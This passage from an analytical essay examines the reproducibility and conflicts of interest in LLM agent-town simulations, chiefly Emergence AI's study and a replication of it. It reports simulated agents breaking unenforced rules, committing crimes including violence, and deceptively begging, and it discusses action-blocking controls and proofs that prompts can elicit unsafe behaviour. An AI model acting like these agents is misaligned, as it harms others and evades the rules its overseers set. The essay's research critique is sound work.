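The calculation works only if both tests measure the same behaviour and favour their makers equally. Neither condition is safe to assume for the 2025 exercise, because each company used tests it had developed for its own purposes. The companies could learn more by also exchanging tests and each running both sets on both families. A difference between the families that appeared in all four combinations of company and test set would be hard to attribute to either company. Even then, the exercise couldn't reveal a weakness that both companies had overlooked.

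### A town that belongs to a safety company

Emergence AI doesn't develop any of the four models in its towns, so it has no obvious reason to favour Claude over Grok. But it sells the kind of remedy it recommends on the basis of all five towns together, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Akkil and colleagues end their blog post by calling for "formally verified safety architectures" as a foundation for autonomous AI. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule. According to Emergence AI's *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems*, the company offers businesses "formally verified, risk-managed agent networks". Two of the paper's six authors, Satya Nitta and Ravi Kokku, appear as co-founders in Emergence AI's *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on*.

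Akkil and colleagues conclude that the software around an agent should check every action and block those that fail a fixed condition. Their town already does this in a small way, because an agent can't vote unless it is at the town hall, regardless of its output or reasoning. They base their conclusion partly on earlier proofs that training and filtering can't guarantee safety. One of these, by Wolf and colleagues, shows that if a model has any chance of producing some behaviour, a suitable prompt can bring it out. The other support comes from the towns, where agents broke rules that existed only as text.

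This is a sensible idea that needs little evidence from the towns, since an agent that has no way to call a punching tool won't punch anyone. A buyer would also want to know how much useful work such checks prevent, and whether agents find other ways to do harm. The buyer can't learn this from the five towns, because none of them had a verified block on violence to compare with the rest.

Some of the results also fit a different conclusion. The Claude agents had the same attack tools and the same unenforced rules, and they committed no crimes in 15 days. An AI developer could present that town as evidence for better training, with about as much justification as Emergence AI has for presenting the Grok town as evidence for verification. The worst conduct in the Claude town was begging under false pretences in ordinary messages, which a check on which tools an agent may call wouldn't have stopped.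 The proofs don't settle the matter either, because they concern what a determined attacker could make a model do and give little information about how often a model will misbehave when nobody is attacking it.

The company has made stronger claims in an interview than in its paper. Nitta told Mishra, who interviewed him for Verdict, that "no amount of model-level guardrails" would keep such systems from becoming unpredictable over time. When Mishra asked how confident anyone could be that the differences came from the models, Nitta said the team had held everything else constant, which gave it "a strong basis" for saying that the model played a major role. He added that prompts, memory, tools and incentives matter too. He did not mention chance, and a buyer who had read only the interview would not learn that the paper disclaims causal claims about the models.

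The company also decides what outsiders can check. It has released the prompts, the ten character profiles, the town's constitution, the configuration and the logs of the five published runs. It has not released the engine, the program that runs the town, which is built on the company's internal software for managing agents. So outsiders can check the crime counts in the published runs but can't do new runs.

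The unpublished repeat runs matter for the same reason. Even an honest person can introduce bias when choosing a "representative" run, because a striking run is easy to mistake for a typical one. If a town survives half the time and a company runs it five times, there is a 97 per cent chance that the town survives in at least one run, and the same chance that it dies out in at least one. Nothing suggests that Akkil and colleagues picked their runs to make a point, but readers can't rule it out, and a dramatic run brings more publicity than a dull one, as Angelo's headline in Fortune shows.

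The main text of the paper has no statement on funding or competing interests. The first page names the authors' employer, Emergence AI, which makes clear that this is not university research, but a reader has to visit the company's website to find out what it sells. Still, Emergence AI built and ran an elaborate simulation and released enough material for other people to find faults in the study, which is more than many academic simulation projects have released.

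### The model behind the name

Even a study with no commercial ties depends on the developers whose services it uses. A developer can put a new model behind an old name, add a safety filter, change a default setting or withdraw a model. Researchers can mistake the effects of any of these for the model's character. For example, Birch will seem to calm down if a new filter blocks some of its angrier messages halfway through a study.

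Zheng and colleagues, whose experiment on conversation among identical agents appeared in November 2026, disclose in a footnote that one of their comparisons requested DeepSeek models under two different names. The comparison used three runs per condition in each scenario. The program requested "deepseek-chat" for the runs in which agents talked to each other and "deepseek-v4-flash" for the runs in which they had the same briefings but didn't talk. The researchers didn't record the exact versions that the service supplied.

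The two conditions were supposed to differ only in whether the agents talked. They may also have differed in the model, and then the measured effect would be

measured effect = effect of conversation + effect of changing the model

with no way to tell the two apart. The names may have led to the same model, since a general name such as "deepseek-chat" often points to whichever version is current. In that case, there is no problem. The missing fact is which model answered, and only DeepSeek might still be able to supply it.

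The footnote affects one of six models in the study. For their main results, Zheng and colleagues ran a Qwen model on their own computers, where no developer could change it between conditions. That is the safest arrangement, but it rules out Claude, GPT and the other commercial models that most people want to compare. For those, besides requesting a fixed version, a researcher can ask the model the same few dozen questions every day of the study. If the answers suddenly change, the researcher won't know what the developer did, but has reason not to combine the runs from before and after the change.

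Retirement causes a more lasting problem, because once a developer withdraws a commercial model, nobody outside the company can repeat a study of it. Akkil and colleagues promise to name the closest successor for any model in their study that is withdrawn. Others can repeat the procedure on the successor, but that can't strictly confirm the original result, since a different result could come from the change of model. A similar result would be evidence that the behaviour lasts from one version to the next, which is useful for a claim about a family.

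Developers could do more than anyone else to make these tests repeatable. They could keep retired models available to researchers, perhaps at a higher price and a lower speed, or agree to rerun a published test on request. They could also publish a dated list of changes to each service, including changes to filters.

### One attempt to rebuild the Grok town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues met two obstacles when they tried to repeat the Grok town in autumn 2026. They asked Emergence AI for the engine at the end of October and had no answer a month later, so they wrote their own from the released material. xAI had also retired the version of Grok 4.1 Fast used in the original town, so the team used a version of Grok 4.20 instead.

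Three runs of the town under identical rules produced between 0 and 33 crimes each. In five later runs with larger rewards for crime, the agents committed 191 crimes. Anchor, the mediator whose role recommends physical confrontation, committed 152 of them.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted their rules until the town resembled the original, so these figures don't confirm that Grok towns are violent. They added paid work after every agent in their first pilot runs starved. For the later runs, they chose the smallest reward for crime that produced at least ten crimes a day in a pilot. The average of about 13 crimes a day in those runs is therefore close to the level they had selected for. The variation between runs and Anchor's share are more informative, because the researchers didn't adjust the rules to produce either. A single run could have supported a headline about peaceful or violent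 Grok agents, depending on which run it was.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues declare an interest in the result. They designed a system for enforcing rules between agents, and showing a town full of unruly agents strengthens the case for it. Emergence AI has an interest in the same result, so the second study is a less independent check than one run by a sceptic. Hyland-Wood and colleagues reduced the room for bias by publishing their code and all 95 of their runs, including the pilots.

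### What a report should disclose

Ye and colleagues offer a form for this purpose, the Social Simulation Audit Card. The researcher first states the claim and lists the design choices that might affect it. Before testing those choices, the researcher writes down which ones to vary and what result would mean the claim still holds. After testing, the researcher reports how much each change moved the result and revises the claim to fit.

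The card separates changes that are part of the subject being studied from changes that aren't, and Ye and colleagues' simulated social network has examples of both. They counted an echo chamber as forming when more than half of the agents' interactions were with others who shared their view. In three versions of the network, which differed slightly in how many links like-minded agents had to each other at the start, the share was 46, 54 and 54 per cent, so an echo chamber formed in two of the three. Real networks differ in this way too, so the finding isn't an error, but the claim has to say that echo chambers form where like-minded people already have enough links. The card calls such a claim *scope-limited*. When the researchers changed which agents had the most connections, the share stayed between 69 and 76 per cent. An echo chamber formed every time, so that claim was *robust* to the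 change.

Rewriting a persona as a bullet list, by contrast, doesn't change the society under study. If the result depends on it, the card labels the claim *implementation-sensitive*. In the fishery, the growth rate of the fish stock is part of the subject, so if Alder beats Birch only when fish grow fast, the investigator has learned something about the two models. If Alder wins only when the rules are in a table, the investigator has no finding about fisheries to report. The fourth label, *inconclusive*, covers cases where the evidence doesn't settle the question.

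Ye and colleagues expect the objection that nobody has the resources to test every choice. They answer partly with their rule that stronger claims need stronger audits. They add that researchers help those who come after them by saying which choices remain untested. This seems right, but the people who make the strongest claims about model families, and so need the strongest audits, are often journalists and marketing departments, who run no tests at all.

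The card deals with what a researcher claims. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, deal with the files that someone else would need to repeat the work. They divide a simulation into four parts and describe each in a separate configuration file:

- the environment, including what each agent can see and do
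- the agents, including their models, prompts and memory
- the engine, which decides who acts and when
- the evaluation, meaning every measure and how to calculate it.

This division lets a researcher replace one part without changing the other three. In one of their case studies, Sarangi and colleagues asked what makes simulated users write in different styles. Switching from GPT-4o mini to the larger GPT-4o made the agents' posts more varied, but rewording the prompts to give agents distinct goals had a larger effect on the differences between agents. Someone who had changed the model and the prompts together could easily have attributed the whole effect to the model.

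Their software saves each run's full configuration, random seeds, event log and evaluation results, and links them to the hypothesis the run was meant to test. The configuration file records the name of the model the program requested but, as the DeepSeek footnote illustrates, it can't record which model the service supplied unless the service reports it.

These two proposals and the failures described above suggest what a comparison of model families should disclose:

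1. The claim, including the models and conditions it covers.
2. The exact version of each model, the dates of the runs and any changes to the service in between.
3. The full prompts, tools and settings, with the code if possible.
4. Every run, including pilots and runs that crashed.
5. Complete logs.
6. The main outcome and the planned analysis, with proof that they came first.
7. Who paid for the study, who employs the researchers and what those organisations sell.

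The usual proof for the sixth item is *pre-registration*, in which researchers deposit a dated plan with a public archive before the first run. This prevents them from choosing the measure, perhaps unknowingly, after seeing the results. If two towns are equally good and each of eleven indicators favours one or the other as if by the toss of a coin, the town the researcher prefers will win on at least one indicator 99.95 per cent of the time. Surprises are a good reason to build an open world, and although researchers can't register them in advance, they can register a prediction about one they have seen and run the town again.

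The table applies the list to Emergence World and to the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

| Item | Akkil and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Disclaim rankings, but attribute crime to the model | State three conditions that the main claim must meet |
| Versions and dates | List the versions; some dates appear in the results | Didn't record the DeepSeek versions |
| Prompts and code | Released the prompts, not the engine | Released the code |
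| Every run | Published one per town out of "several" | Report 168 runs, which they call a selected dataset |
| Logs | Released for the published runs | Released their data |
| Outcomes fixed in advance | Give eleven indicators and no main one | Name a main outcome, but didn't register it |
| Interests | Name their employer, but not what it sells | Name a joint laboratory with Alibaba, which makes their main model |

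Zheng and colleagues do better on most items, and their omissions matter less. The Alibaba connection is a minor concern, since they don't rank Qwen against its competitors. A larger concern is that they didn't register their main outcome in advance. They gave their agents three kinds of test unrelated to the discussion: a personality questionnaire, a test of conformity and a test of consistency. The questionnaire met their criteria in both scenarios, while the other two each met them in only one. They name the questionnaire as the main outcome. They may well have decided this beforehand, and they report all three results, but a dated plan would have removed the doubt. They did fix the design of one later addition, the agents that reasoned alone, before they looked at its results.

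Emergence World's gaps are more serious because many people have used the study to claim that Claude agents are safer than Grok agents. Nobody can check that claim without the repeat runs, and testing it on new models requires the engine. The company's reluctance to release the engine is understandable, since doing so might give competitors something valuable. The other gaps would be easy to fill. If Emergence AI kept the logs of its repeat runs, it could publish them without running another town, and it could add a sentence about what it sells at the end of the paper.
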